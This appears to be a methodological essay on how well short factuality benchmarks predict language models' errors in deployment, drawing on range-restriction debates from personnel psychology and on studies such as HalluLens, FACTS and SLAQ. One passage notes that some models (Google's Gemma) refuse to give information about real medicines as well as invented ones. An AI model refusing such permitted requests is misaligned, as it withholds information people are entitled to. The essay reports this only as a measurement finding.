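Sackett and colleagues had calculated that indirect restriction matters much only when the test correlates at about 0.70 or more with the basis for hiring and the firm hires a small share of applicants. Different kinds of selection method rarely correlate above 0.50. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) dispute this in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. They find that high correlations with the basis for hiring are plausible, cite studies in which firms hired 30% of applicants or fewer, and argue that Sackett and colleagues' formula understated the loss of validity. The interview example above partly supports the critics, since a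 modest correlation of 0.5 reduced the test's validity by a quarter, but that required a strict and fairly accurate interview.

Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, answered that they support correction whenever the necessary information exists. Meta-analyses usually lack that information because the original studies rarely report how the firm chose its workers. They accept that severe restriction can occur in concurrent studies but consider it implausible that it occurred in most of the studies.

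A 1984 review by Schmitt and others found roughly equal validities in concurrent and predictive studies, and Oh, Mendoza and Le quoted it as a sign that restriction is similar in both. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, pointed out that the quotation omits the rest of the sentence, which reports lower validities in predictive studies where the firm had used the test for hiring. For cognitive ability tests, the average correlation was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the firm ignored the scores, and 0.26 where it used them. One would expect this pattern if using a test for hiring restricts the range of scores, though the studies may have differed in other ways.

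A second body of data comes from the General Aptitude Test Battery, which American state employment offices used to guide jobseekers. Hunter had no applicants' scores, so in 1983 he pooled the workers from all jobs as a substitute. The spread of their scores was about 50% larger than among workers within a single job. Sackett and colleagues repeated the calculation on a newer set of studies with about 38,000 people, nearly the same number as Hunter's. They also shrank the pooled spread by 10%, because people who apply for one job vary less than the whole workforce. The applicants' estimated spread was then only 6% larger than that of workers within a single job. Another team's reanalysis of the older studies gives about 16% after the same adjustment. Case 2 raises a correlation of 0.31 to 0.33 if the spread is 6% larger, 0.35 if it is 16% larger and 0.44 if it is 50% larger, but these figures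 are rough because the restriction was indirect.

Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*, defend Hunter's use of the whole workforce as the reference population for the battery's original purpose, career counseling, because a client could go into almost any job. They accept that validities may be lower in local hiring. They also doubt that people sort themselves into jobs by ability, since people judge their own ability poorly, and this doubt is in tension with Kulikowski's argument. They add that validity depends on the choice of criterion. In a set of Hunter's studies outside the battery, cognitive ability correlated 0.49 with hands-on tests of job skills and only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings, both uncorrected for range restriction. This difference of 0.22 is larger than the drop from 0.51 to 0.31.

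Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "considered estimation" versus "conservative estimation"*, argue for different methodological choices. One of their main concerns is that a ranking can compare one method's validity after correction for range restriction with another's uncorrected validity. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of the objections are unrelated to the principle of conservative estimation.

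Sackett and colleagues seem to be right that researchers shouldn't apply a correction from one group of studies to another without showing that the groups are alike. Their critics are right that an uncorrected figure can be too low, and that a deliberately cautious estimate is still biased. The lesson for someone studying language models is that both sides accept the formulas but still disagree substantially about the answer, because they disagree about the spread of scores in the population of interest.

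### Pools of models that are too narrow or too wide

Suppose that, across a broad range of models, accuracy on a short factuality test has a standard deviation of 15 points and correlates 0.80 with accuracy in deployment. If a researcher studies only models whose scores have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, the expected correlation is 0.55. For a few leading models with a standard deviation of 3 points, it is 0.26. If two models are chosen at random, the chance that the one with the higher test score is also more accurate in deployment is 80% in the broad range, 69% in the second group and 58% among the leading models.

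Which correction formula fits depends on how the researcher picks the models. Picking the top ten on SimpleQA restricts the range of SimpleQA scores directly, while picking the ten models reputed to be most capable overall restricts it indirectly, perhaps severely, because general capability and factual recall tend to improve together. Developers also select models when they decide which versions to release.

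A test near its ceiling also gives leading models similar scores, but it does so because its questions are too easy to show any differences in what the models know. Chance then accounts for more of the remaining differences in scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the models' chance errors are independent. If the models' true accuracies average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the test's reliability is about 0.98. If they average 96.5% with a standard deviation of 1 point, it is about 0.75. Case 2 can't correct for this, because it assumes that a one-point difference means the same at every level. Going from 97% to 98% may take much more knowledge than going from 50% to 51%. A better remedy is to replace the easy questions, as Artificial Analysis did with AA-Omniscience in October 2026.

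Mixing very small and very large models creates the opposite problem. Suppose ten small models average 10% on the test and 70% accuracy in deployment, while ten large ones average 60% and 95%. Within each group, test scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, deployment accuracy has one of 3 points, and the two are uncorrelated. The correlation across all twenty models is still 0.95. The test distinguishes large models from small ones, which a buyer could already do by price, but it doesn't help the buyer choose among the large models.

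The range restriction formula would not expose the problem either. Adjusting the correlation of 0.95 for the narrower spread of scores within one group gives an expected correlation of 0.53, but the true figure is zero. The formula assumes a single linear trend across all the models, whereas these models form two clusters with no linear trend within either. A researcher can check for this by calculating the correlation within each group, or by testing whether factuality scores predict errors better than a model's size or release date does.

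### Which population does a buyer need?

An employer wants to know how well a test will work among future applicants, so applicants are a sensible reference population. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, calls the use of corrected validities for selection "a dubious practice". He argues that range restriction is part of the real world and that correcting for it departs from reality. Sackett and colleagues answer that a firm must choose among its applicants, who vary more than the workers it has already hired.

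For a buyer choosing among three leading models, however, the applicant pool is just the narrow shortlist. A correlation corrected to cover every model on the market would describe how well the test works for a choice this buyer doesn't face. The most relevant correlation would be an uncorrected one from other models about as strong as those on the shortlist. Three models are far too few to calculate it, so a study would need to collect comparable models from several developers, probably over several rounds of releases. A buyer deciding between a flagship model and a cheap small one does need a correlation from a wider pool.

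As with job applicants, the higher-scoring model is more likely to be the more accurate in deployment when the gap between the two scores is larger. With the figures above (a correlation of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 15 points), a model that leads by 3 points has a 57% chance of being more accurate. The chance rises to 83% for a 15-point lead and 97% for a 30-point lead. These odds don't depend on how many weak models are in the pool, as long as the strong models follow the same line with the same scatter around it. That condition could easily fail, particularly near a test's ceiling, so the researcher has to check it on strong models.

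Researchers who still want to correct for range restriction can run the test on any pool of models they like and measure the spread of scores. Psychologists may not be able to do the same for job applicants, because an employer may never have tested the people it turned down. But AI researchers have no good reason to prefer one pool to another, because there is no agreed list of "all language models". Such a list could include or exclude last year's models, count each fine-tuned copy separately or only once, and weight models equally or by use.

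The corrected correlation depends heavily on the choice of reference population. If the correlation among leading models is 0.30, the corrected value is 0.43 for a reference population with 1.5 times their spread, 0.53 for one with twice the spread, and 0.78 for one with four times the spread. Someone could therefore make a test look more valid by adding tiny models to the reference population to widen its spread.

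The correction also doesn't reduce the uncertainty from a small sample. With ten independent models, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.78. Correcting both ends for a population with twice the spread gives a wider interval, from −0.66 to 0.93, even if the researcher knows that spread exactly. If researchers reported the uncorrected correlation, the models studied and the spread of their scores, readers could choose and apply their own correction.

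### When to correct for noise between model measurements

Researchers may also want to correct a correlation for measurement error, using the attenuation formula. Sackett and colleagues advise correcting for unreliability in the criterion first and for range restriction second, because the reliability estimate usually comes from the restricted group too. With a criterion reliability of 0.46, an observed correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.59. If the reference population has twice the spread of the restricted group, the second correction raises it to 0.83. This is more than double the observed correlation, and it depends heavily on the reliability estimate and the ratio of spreads, both of which may be poorly known.

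In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) examine when researchers can safely correct correlations between measurements taken from trained models. Their work concerns noise rather than range restriction. In one example, they used two training runs and 100 classes of about 500 images each. Within each class, they correlated two scores for how hard an image is for a model to learn. The attenuation formula divides by the square roots of the estimated reliabilities, some of which were close to zero. It returned impossible correlations, beyond 1 or −1, in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

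Li and Ni prove that, under fairly general conditions, the expected squared error is still infinite when the reliabilities are estimated from separate training runs, because an estimated reliability can always land just above zero. The risk falls quickly as the number of units grows or the measurements become more reliable.

They propose correcting only if both reliabilities pass a significance test. If either fails, the researcher reports the uncorrected correlation and says that it is uncorrected. If both pass, the researcher divides by the upper confidence bounds of the reliabilities instead of the estimates. This is conservative because a higher reliability means a smaller correction. Sackett and colleagues likewise consider the higher of two reliability estimates the conservative choice.

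In simulations with a true correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.2, the rule left the correlation uncorrected 94% of the time with 20 units and 87% of the time with 50. With 500 units, it did so only 12% of the time and cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. The rule therefore does little harm in small samples but usually doesn't help much.

In a validity study of short factuality tests, each data point would be a model, and there would be perhaps only 20 of them. The measure of doubtful reliability would be the error count in deployment. To estimate its reliability, fact-checkers would need at least two separate batches of answers from each model.

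Li and Ni also had to deal with shared errors, because the attenuation formula holds only when the errors in the two measures are uncorrelated. The errors in their two difficulty scores correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run, so they took the scores from different runs. With all 50,000 images, their rule then raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. For factuality, the equivalent precaution would be to use different graders for the short test and the deployed system's answers.

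Some differences between measurements come from the test settings rather than noise. On a set of school science questions, Li and Ni found that the small model Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but Qwen led by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen 6.4 points ahead and hides the reversal. Li and Ni recommend averaging over details that researchers don't specify when they state a result, such as the exact wording of the instructions, and reporting separate results for settings that they do specify, such as the number of examples. By that rule, a model's accuracy with web search and its accuracy without it are separate measurements, and researchers should calculate a validity coefficient for each.

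## Correlations between tests across many models

Researchers can give the same models several tests and correlate the scores. Such studies are easy to run because nobody has to check answers from a product in use. But they usually compare one benchmark with another, so Robertson and Kandola's warning applies, and a correlation between the two doesn't show that either predicts errors in deployment.

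Many of these studies use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order in which two tests put the models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### Ratings from people

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmark scores with people's ratings of chatbot answers, a measure closer to real use. Paid annotators read answers from Meta's Llama 2 chat models next to answers from GPT-3.5 and marked on a seven-point scale which they preferred. The comparisons covered 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations, each rated by at least three annotators. Schaeffer and colleagues then correlated the average ratings in 55 categories with scores on 160 benchmarks.

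Scores on most benchmarks correlated strongly with the ratings. Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two sets of short factual questions, had some of the highest average correlations. But ratings for open question answering and for language assistance (such as making a sentence sound friendlier) were nearly uncorrelated with most benchmarks, and ratings for safety tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. The result for open question answering surprised the researchers because several of their benchmarks consist of open questions.

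These figures all come from only four models, which have 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters and otherwise differ little. Two unrelated measures will put four models in the same order one time in 24. The 160 benchmarks and 55 categories form 8,800 pairs, so chance alone would produce about 370 perfect rank correlations. Even if the four models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.45 to nearly 1 for an observed correlation of 0.9, and from −0.96 to 0.96 for an observed correlation of zero. The close agreement, and the lack of agreement on open questions, are therefore both weak evidence.

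Schaeffer and colleagues also report that three underlying dimensions account for the whole table of correlations, but with four models there can't be more than three. They fitted regressions that predicted a held-out model's ratings fairly well, but each regression had about 150 predictors and used data from only three models, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from the results. The ratings also measure preference rather than accuracy. An annotator who doesn't know the answer may well prefer a fluent false answer to an honest "I don't know".

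### Short answers, long answers and invented names

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models from six developers, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o. The short test has 5,000 questions generated from Wikipedia articles. A second test has 250 prompts that call for at least a paragraph. A language model splits each long answer into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia, and precision is the share that Wikipedia supports. The third test asks about things that don't exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and a model fails if it describes them as real.

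Bang and colleagues don't report how the short test correlates with the other two, but their tables contain the scores needed to calculate it. The signs below are set so that a positive number means models that do better on the short test also tend to do better on the other task.

| Measure on the short test | Precision of long answers | Not describing invented things |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 0.49 | 0.05 |
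| Wrong, of questions attempted | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, of all questions | 0.58 | 0.84 |

If the 13 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.10 to 0.87 for the correlation of 0.62, and 0.53 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.84. The uncertainty is larger than that because four of the models are versions of Llama and most of the others also share a family with another model in the set.

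A model's accuracy on short questions barely predicts how it handles invented names. Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of the short questions and so got the fewest right, 9%, but it was second best at not describing invented things. GPT-4o got the most right, 53%, and had the most precise long answers, but came tenth on invented names. The rate of declining short questions correlates 0.82 with success on invented names, so mainly a readiness to decline carries over between these two tasks. Declining isn't always good judgement, since the short questions all have answers in Wikipedia, and Google's Gemma models refuse to give information about both real and invented medicines.

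The correlations with long answers could be too high, because both tests draw on the same collection of Wikipedia articles and Llama models grade everything, which may favour the four Llama models throughout. They could also be too low, because scores for long answers are sensitive to arbitrary choices. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained one small model with five methods meant to make it more factual. The choice of judge, the evidence source and the number of claims that count as a complete answer each changed the scores more than any of the five methods did. Common scoring systems also give credit for true claims that are irrelevant to the question, and leaving those out lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. Part of the gap between 0.62 and 1 may therefore be noise in the long-answer scores. Asking for the same facts in both formats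 gives a cleaner comparison than using two separate sets of questions.

The agreement between two hallucination tests of the same kind is a useful yardstick. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares how 20 models rank on a fixed set of factual questions and on freshly generated ones. The two rankings put 77.9% of the 190 possible pairs of models in the same order, and models moved 3.5 places on average. The top four models kept their positions, which accounts for 70 of the pairs that agree. Among the other sixteen models, only about 65% of pairs were in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

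### Memory, search and supplied documents

*The FACTS Leaderboard* covers more kinds of work than HalluLens. Its memory part is a closed-book short factuality test. In the search part, the model answers with the help of a search tool, and in the grounding part it writes a long answer that a supplied document must support. A fourth part asks questions about images. The search and grounding tasks resemble deployed products, but they are still benchmarks with automatic judges. Google gives the scores of 15 models without correlating the parts. The rank correlations of the memory part with the other three, calculated from those scores, are:

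| Memory and | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.23 | −0.32 to 0.67 |
| Grounding in a document | 0.28 | −0.27 to 0.69 |
| Images | 0.54 | 0.04 to 0.82 |

Search and grounding scores have a correlation of only 0.04. The intervals are wide enough to allow a moderately strong correlation between memory and search, but one of 0.8 would be hard to reconcile with these scores.

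Measurement error can't explain the low correlations. Each score on the memory, search and grounding parts has a margin of error of only about two points, while the models' search scores range from 60% to 84%. Range restriction on the memory test is not a good explanation either, since those scores range from 16% to 76%. However, all 15 models are fairly recent commercial ones, and adding much weaker models would probably raise every correlation.

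A model's rank on one of these skills can differ greatly from its rank on another. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were nearly level on memory, at 57.1% and 55.8%, but o3 scored 36.2% on grounding and GPT-5 scored 69.6%. The memory scores would not have helped a buyer choose between the two for summarizing contracts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on memory and thirteenth on search.

Some of the mismatch may come from abstention, because the memory part reports only accuracy. If the Claude models in the FACTS suite are as cautious as Claude Opus 4 was on SimpleQA Verified, their low memory scores understate how reliable they are. Without the four Claude models, the correlation between memory and search rises to 0.39, which is still modest.

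The image part scores models separately on covering the essential facts and on avoiding contradictions. Memory accuracy correlates 0.59 with coverage but only 0.33 with avoiding contradictions. With 15 models, that difference could easily be chance, but it is also what we would expect if memory accuracy predicts how much information a model can provide better than it predicts how often its answers contain false claims.

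### The general capability factor

Two factuality tests can correlate across models simply because larger and newer models do better on most benchmarks. If a short factuality test and a test of long answers each correlate 0.8 with general capability and have nothing else in common, they will correlate 0.64 with each other (0.8 × 0.8). A mathematics test that correlated 0.8 with capability would predict scores on the long-answer test just as well.

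Psychologists found the same pattern in people over a century ago. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single general factor can summarize much of the difference between them. The pattern is very strong in language models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) took scores from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in July 2026 on twelve benchmarks, one of which penalizes hallucination. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average rank correlation was 0.79. Ninety-six entries had all twelve scores, but some were the same model at different reasoning settings. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models.

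Release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's general factor. When Zhu subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, the factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to just under 60%. So a strong general factor remains even among models of the same age.

Among open models, researchers can control for size instead of date. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as detecting sarcasm or working out which shape a piece of code would draw. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each subtask's score from the number of parameters, and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the correlations for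 a few pairs of subtasks became slightly negative.

That drop shows that differences in model size alone inflate correlations between tests, even tests as different as sarcasm and geometry. Much of the remaining correlation of 0.48 probably reflects general capability that the parameter count misses, rather than anything specific the subtasks share. Size accounted for only 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the subtask, and models of equal size also differ in the amount and quality of their training. Many models on that leaderboard are also modified copies of a few originals, so there are fewer than 4,395 independent cases.

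*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 across 14 models (95% interval about 0.54 to 0.95) between the accuracy of their Chinese-language descriptions of people and things and their ability to mark false passages in other texts. The paper suggests that both tasks depend on remembered facts. This is plausible, but a more capable model would probably do better at both tasks anyway. The comparison doesn't control for this general factor, which makes the correlation hard to interpret.

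Benchmark scores can also correlate because the benchmarks have the same format. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, grouped by what each is supposed to measure, such as knowledge, reasoning or bias. Capability benchmarks often correlated as strongly with benchmarks for a different ability as with others for the same one. In some cases, sharing a question format or scoring method mattered more than measuring the same thing. The accuracy score on one well-known test of social bias behaved more like a reasoning score than like scores on other bias tests. When scores on two sets of short questions correlate highly, some of the correlation may therefore come from their shared format, and that part would not carry over to a product that writes reports.

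### TruthfulQA and "safetywashing"

TruthfulQA, another factuality test, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Developers used to cite it as evidence that a model was truthful. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether it measured anything beyond capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on its results on a dozen ordinary benchmarks. Scores on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the capability scores and 0.83 with the amount of computation used in training. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that measure much the same thing. They argue that a developer could train a bigger model and present the resulting rise in its TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, a practice they call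 safetywashing.

TruthfulQA looks more distinct from general capability in other data. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) fitted a general factor to six benchmarks for 3,792 models. TruthfulQA correlated 0.65 with the factor, while four of the other five benchmarks correlated between 0.92 and nearly 1. The factor left 57% of the variance in TruthfulQA unexplained. The two studies used different pools of models, and Federiakin's single-factor model fitted the data poorly by most standards, so we can't tell from either figure how much TruthfulQA overlaps with general capability.

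Variance in test scores that capability doesn't explain may come from flaws in the test rather than from differences in truthfulness. Bang and colleagues found that TruthfulQA contains some wrong reference answers and has leaked into training data. Both problems would lower its correlation with capability without making it better at predicting errors.

Ren and colleagues' results on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, are more encouraging for factuality tests. Across chat models, the Brier score, which also rewards being right, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. How a measure combines knowing the answer with recognizing when one doesn't can therefore affect whether it duplicates general capability.

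### What a short test adds to a capability score

A buyer usually knows a model's price, release date and rank on general leaderboards before looking at its factuality score. Personnel psychologists use the term "incremental validity" for how much a test improves prediction beyond what the employer already knows. A test can have a high validity coefficient but almost no incremental validity.

Let t be the short test, g a general capability score and y accuracy in deployment. If a linear regression predicts y from both t and g, the share of variance it explains is:

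R² = (r_ty² + r_gy² − 2 × r_ty × r_gy × r_tg) / (1 − r_tg²)

Suppose accuracy in deployment correlates 0.7 with a capability score and 0.6 with a short factuality test. The capability score alone explains 49% of the variance in accuracy. How much the test adds depends on its correlation with the capability score. If that correlation is 0.8, the two together explain 49.4%, so the test is practically useless to someone who already has the capability score. If it is only 0.2, they explain 71%.

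One reason to prefer error and abstention scores to accuracy is that accuracy partly measures model size, which a buyer can often look up. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy on AA-Omniscience rises clearly with size among open models, but larger models do not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, had a better index score than some much larger models. A model's tendency to guess is harder to infer from other information, but measuring it improves the prediction only if the tendency persists in deployment, and a low correlation with capability isn't enough to show that it does.

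The HalluLens scores allow a small test of this idea, because ten of the 13 models are open and have known sizes. Among these ten, the share of attempted short questions that a model got wrong has a rank correlation of 0.62 with the precision of its long answers, with the sign set as before. Model size correlates more strongly with that precision, at 0.83. After controlling for size, the short test's correlation with long-answer precision falls to −0.04, so the short test adds almost nothing to a prediction based on size. But its correlation with success on invented names is 0.73, and remains 0.58 after controlling for size.

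Ten models from four families are too few to establish either result. Even assuming the models are independent, the 95% intervals for the correlations are roughly −0.68 to 0.64 for long answers and −0.13 to 0.90 for invented names. But the pattern fits the findings on AA-Omniscience and calibration. A model's factual knowledge seems to be closely related to its size, while how often it declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge seems to be less closely related.

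Zhu tests on a larger scale whether a single capability score is enough, though for a different outcome. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks done with tools. Zhu predicted each of these four from the other eleven benchmarks, using either one general factor or three factors. With the linear methods, which fitted best, using three factors instead of one reduced mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. With methods based on decision trees, the single factor predicted better. A general score therefore probably misses some useful information, but not much in this case, and Zhu did not test whether a factuality score would supply it.

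To test whether short factuality scores improve predictions of factual errors beyond what capability scores provide, researchers would need both scores and error counts from deployed products for the same models. Schaeffer and colleagues had human ratings but only four models, while the other studies had more models but used benchmarks as their outcome.

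## Experiments that ask for the same facts in short and long answers

Some experiments, unlike HalluLens, ask a model for the same facts twice, first in separate short questions and then in one longer answer. If the model does worse in the longer answer, the choice of facts can't be the reason.

### The SLAQ experiment

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ran this experiment on 16 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Their test, SLAQ, covers 600 topics from English Wikipedia, half with pages among the most viewed and half with pages among the least viewed. For each topic, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions with one correct answer each, and one long query that asks for all five facts. For the Punic Wars, the short questions include when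 the first war took place and who led Carthage in the second. The long query asks the model to discuss the wars and lists the same points in order. The researchers checked every query by hand and corrected the roughly 2% that were faulty.

Each model answered the five short questions and the long query separately, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded every fact. Most models got 30–50% of the facts right in either format. All but the two smallest did better on the short questions. For nearly every model, 73–78% of the facts got the same grade in both formats, either right both times or wrong both times (though the wrong answers could differ). Because this figure hardly varies with model size, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call it an intrinsic property of modern language models.

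### How much of the agreement is chance

Two unrelated sets of answers would also agree fairly often. If a model gets 45% of short answers and 40% of long answers right, and the two are independent, it will be right both times on 18% of facts (0.45 × 0.40) and wrong both times on 33% (0.55 × 0.60), for 51% agreement. Statisticians often report kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the observed agreement is 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.49.

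The same calculation is possible for SLAQ's own models. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues report the share of facts a model gets right in both formats minus the share it gets wrong in both, which ranges from −0.01 to −0.51. This difference equals the sum of the model's two accuracies minus one, so the two accuracies add up to 99% for the most accurate model and 49% for the least accurate. The table assumes 75% agreement and, for the two SLAQ models, equal accuracy in both formats. A ten-point accuracy gap between the formats would change chance agreement by only half a percentage point.

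| | Right both times | Wrong both times | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example (45% and 40% right) | 30% | 45% | 51% | 0.49 |
| Most accurate SLAQ model | 37% | 38% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Least accurate SLAQ model | 12% | 63% | 63% | 0.32 |

Agreement of 75% therefore indicates a closer link between short and long answers in the most accurate model than in the least accurate one, where most of the agreement comes from facts that the model doesn't get right in either format. The narrow range of 73–78% is not good evidence that all models are equally consistent.

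In the 45% and 40% example, a fact that the model got right in a short answer has a 67% chance of being right in the long answer, compared with 18% for a fact it got wrong. The short answer therefore helps predict the long one, but a third of the facts that the model got right in short answers are wrong or missing in the long answer.

Some of that inconsistency is probably grading noise. The grader agreed with a human on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. If its mistakes were independent and equally likely for right and wrong answers, it would grade the short and long answers differently for 12% of facts even if the model were consistent. On the same assumptions, an observed disagreement of 25% corresponds to a true disagreement of about 17%.

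### Position and streaks

In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact the query asked for to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once makes it progressively harder for a model to retrieve facts.

Another explanation is that the later questions are harder. A model writing five questions about an article may well start with the basics and move on to details. This would also fit the results. Most models got no more than 50% of the short questions right, so the first fact in a long answer was right slightly more often than a typical short answer. That would be odd if all five questions were equally hard and combining them only lowered accuracy. Short-answer accuracy by position would help to separate the two explanations, but Obaid ul Islam and colleagues don't report it. Shuffling the order of the facts would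 also help.

They also found that right and wrong answers came in streaks. A model was right 45% of the time just after a right answer and 57% after four right answers in a row. It was right 30% of the time just after a wrong answer and 24% after three wrong answers in a row. They describe this as momentum, in which successes reinforce each other and errors lead to more errors.

Streaks like these can arise without any momentum, because SLAQ mixes well-known topics with obscure ones. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each fact right on half the topics and a 20% chance on the other half, and no answer affects the next. A run of right answers then suggests that the topic is familiar. The model will be right 50% of the time after one right answer and 60% after four, but 33% of the time after one wrong answer and 24% after three. These figures are close to SLAQ's, so its streaks are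 weak evidence that one error causes another.

### Larger models

The models tested in SLAQ are far smaller than those behind leading products, and they didn't know most of the facts. A frontier model would know many more of them, which leaves less room for both the drop in accuracy and the shared errors. SLAQ can show that the format matters for facts near the edge of a model's knowledge, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to larger models.

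In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used facts from Wikidata about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Their prompts for long answers named the facts to include, such as a film's director and running time. They measured accuracy as the share of correct facts among those a model stated without expressing doubt. Accuracy was higher in short answers for nine of the ten models, and the average gap was 5.4 points. So larger models also lose accuracy in longer answers.

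The order of the models hardly changed, however. Across the ten models, accuracy in short answers and accuracy in long ones correlate at 0.98, calculated from Yang and colleagues' scores. The three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters also rank in the same order in both formats, as do the three larger open ones, so size doesn't explain all of the agreement. In HalluLens, which uses different questions in the two formats, the highest correlation with long answers was 0.62. The long format itself therefore seems to have little effect on the ranking. More of the mismatch probably comes from models choosing different facts to write about and from noise in the scoring.

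A correlation of 0.98 is also close to a measure of reliability, because both scores come from the same facts. It is less informative about the strongest models. The four commercial models scored between 76.7% and 86.7% on short answers, but only between 73.7% and 76.9% on long ones. Claude scored 2.5 points higher than GPT-4 on short answers and 1.6 points lower on long ones.

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, chose problems that a model had solved in all three attempts when given each one alone, then put several of them into one prompt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a more recent frontier model, lost about 7 points of accuracy on graduate-level science questions when given ten at once, but only 0.9 points on random batches of six from the whole set.

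Among the open models, Li and colleagues found that reasoning per problem shrank roughly as a power of the number of problems in the prompt, with a median exponent of −0.54. At that rate, each of ten problems gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone (10^−0.54). Models then tend to fail problems that need long reasoning. But accuracy did not fall on a set of factual questions with one-word answers, which need almost no reasoning. This suggests that a capable model can list several known facts without much loss, and that a long answer is more likely to lose accuracy where it requires working something out, which short factuality tests deliberately exclude.

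### Splitting an answer into claims

SLAQ and UNCLE specify the facts in advance, so a grader only has to look for them in the answer. But when a user asks for a biography, the researcher first has to identify the claims in the answer. The standard approach is to split the answer into claims and check each one, as HalluLens does. This approach comes from FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023.

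FActScore compares every claim with a single Wikipedia page, so it can reject true ones. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it would mark a claim about who directed one of his films as unsupported, because the director is named on the film's page, not the actor's. In 2024, another team introduced LongFact, a set of prompts that call for detailed answers on many subjects, and SAFE, a method for checking those answers. SAFE rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, then runs several Google searches on it.

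In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three people check 786 claims from biographies. FActScore agreed with the majority on 70% of the claims and SAFE on 84%. Their own method, which tries Wikipedia first and searches Google once if that fails, agreed on 89%. It took 7 minutes and cost 7 cents per answer, while SAFE took 29 minutes and cost 49 cents.

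The error rate also depends on how finely the checker splits the text. "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born in 1943" has one error, since Ford was born in 1942. The error rate is 100% if the sentence counts as one claim, but 33% if nationality, profession and birth year count separately. *LongRecall* (2025) warns of the same problem when researchers measure how many of the expected facts an answer includes. Checking claims one at a time can also miss errors in how they fit together. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, show that models can combine true claims into a false paragraph when a name is ambiguous.

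### How claim errors add up

Suppose each claim is false with probability p, independently of the others. An answer with n claims is free of errors with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims and a 2% error rate per claim has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. An answer with 40 claims and a 1% error rate has the same chance. A new model could therefore halve its claim-level error rate, write answers twice as long, and leave users just as likely to get an answer with an error. The gains OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 also differed between the claim-level error rate and the share of answers with an error.

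Errors are rarely independent, since a model that knows little about a topic will probably get several things wrong. Suppose that 90% of answers have no errors and the other 10%, on unfamiliar topics, get 20% of their claims wrong. The average error rate is still 2%, but with 20 claims per answer, only about 10% of answers contain an error, compared with 33% if errors were independent. The answers with errors average about four each.

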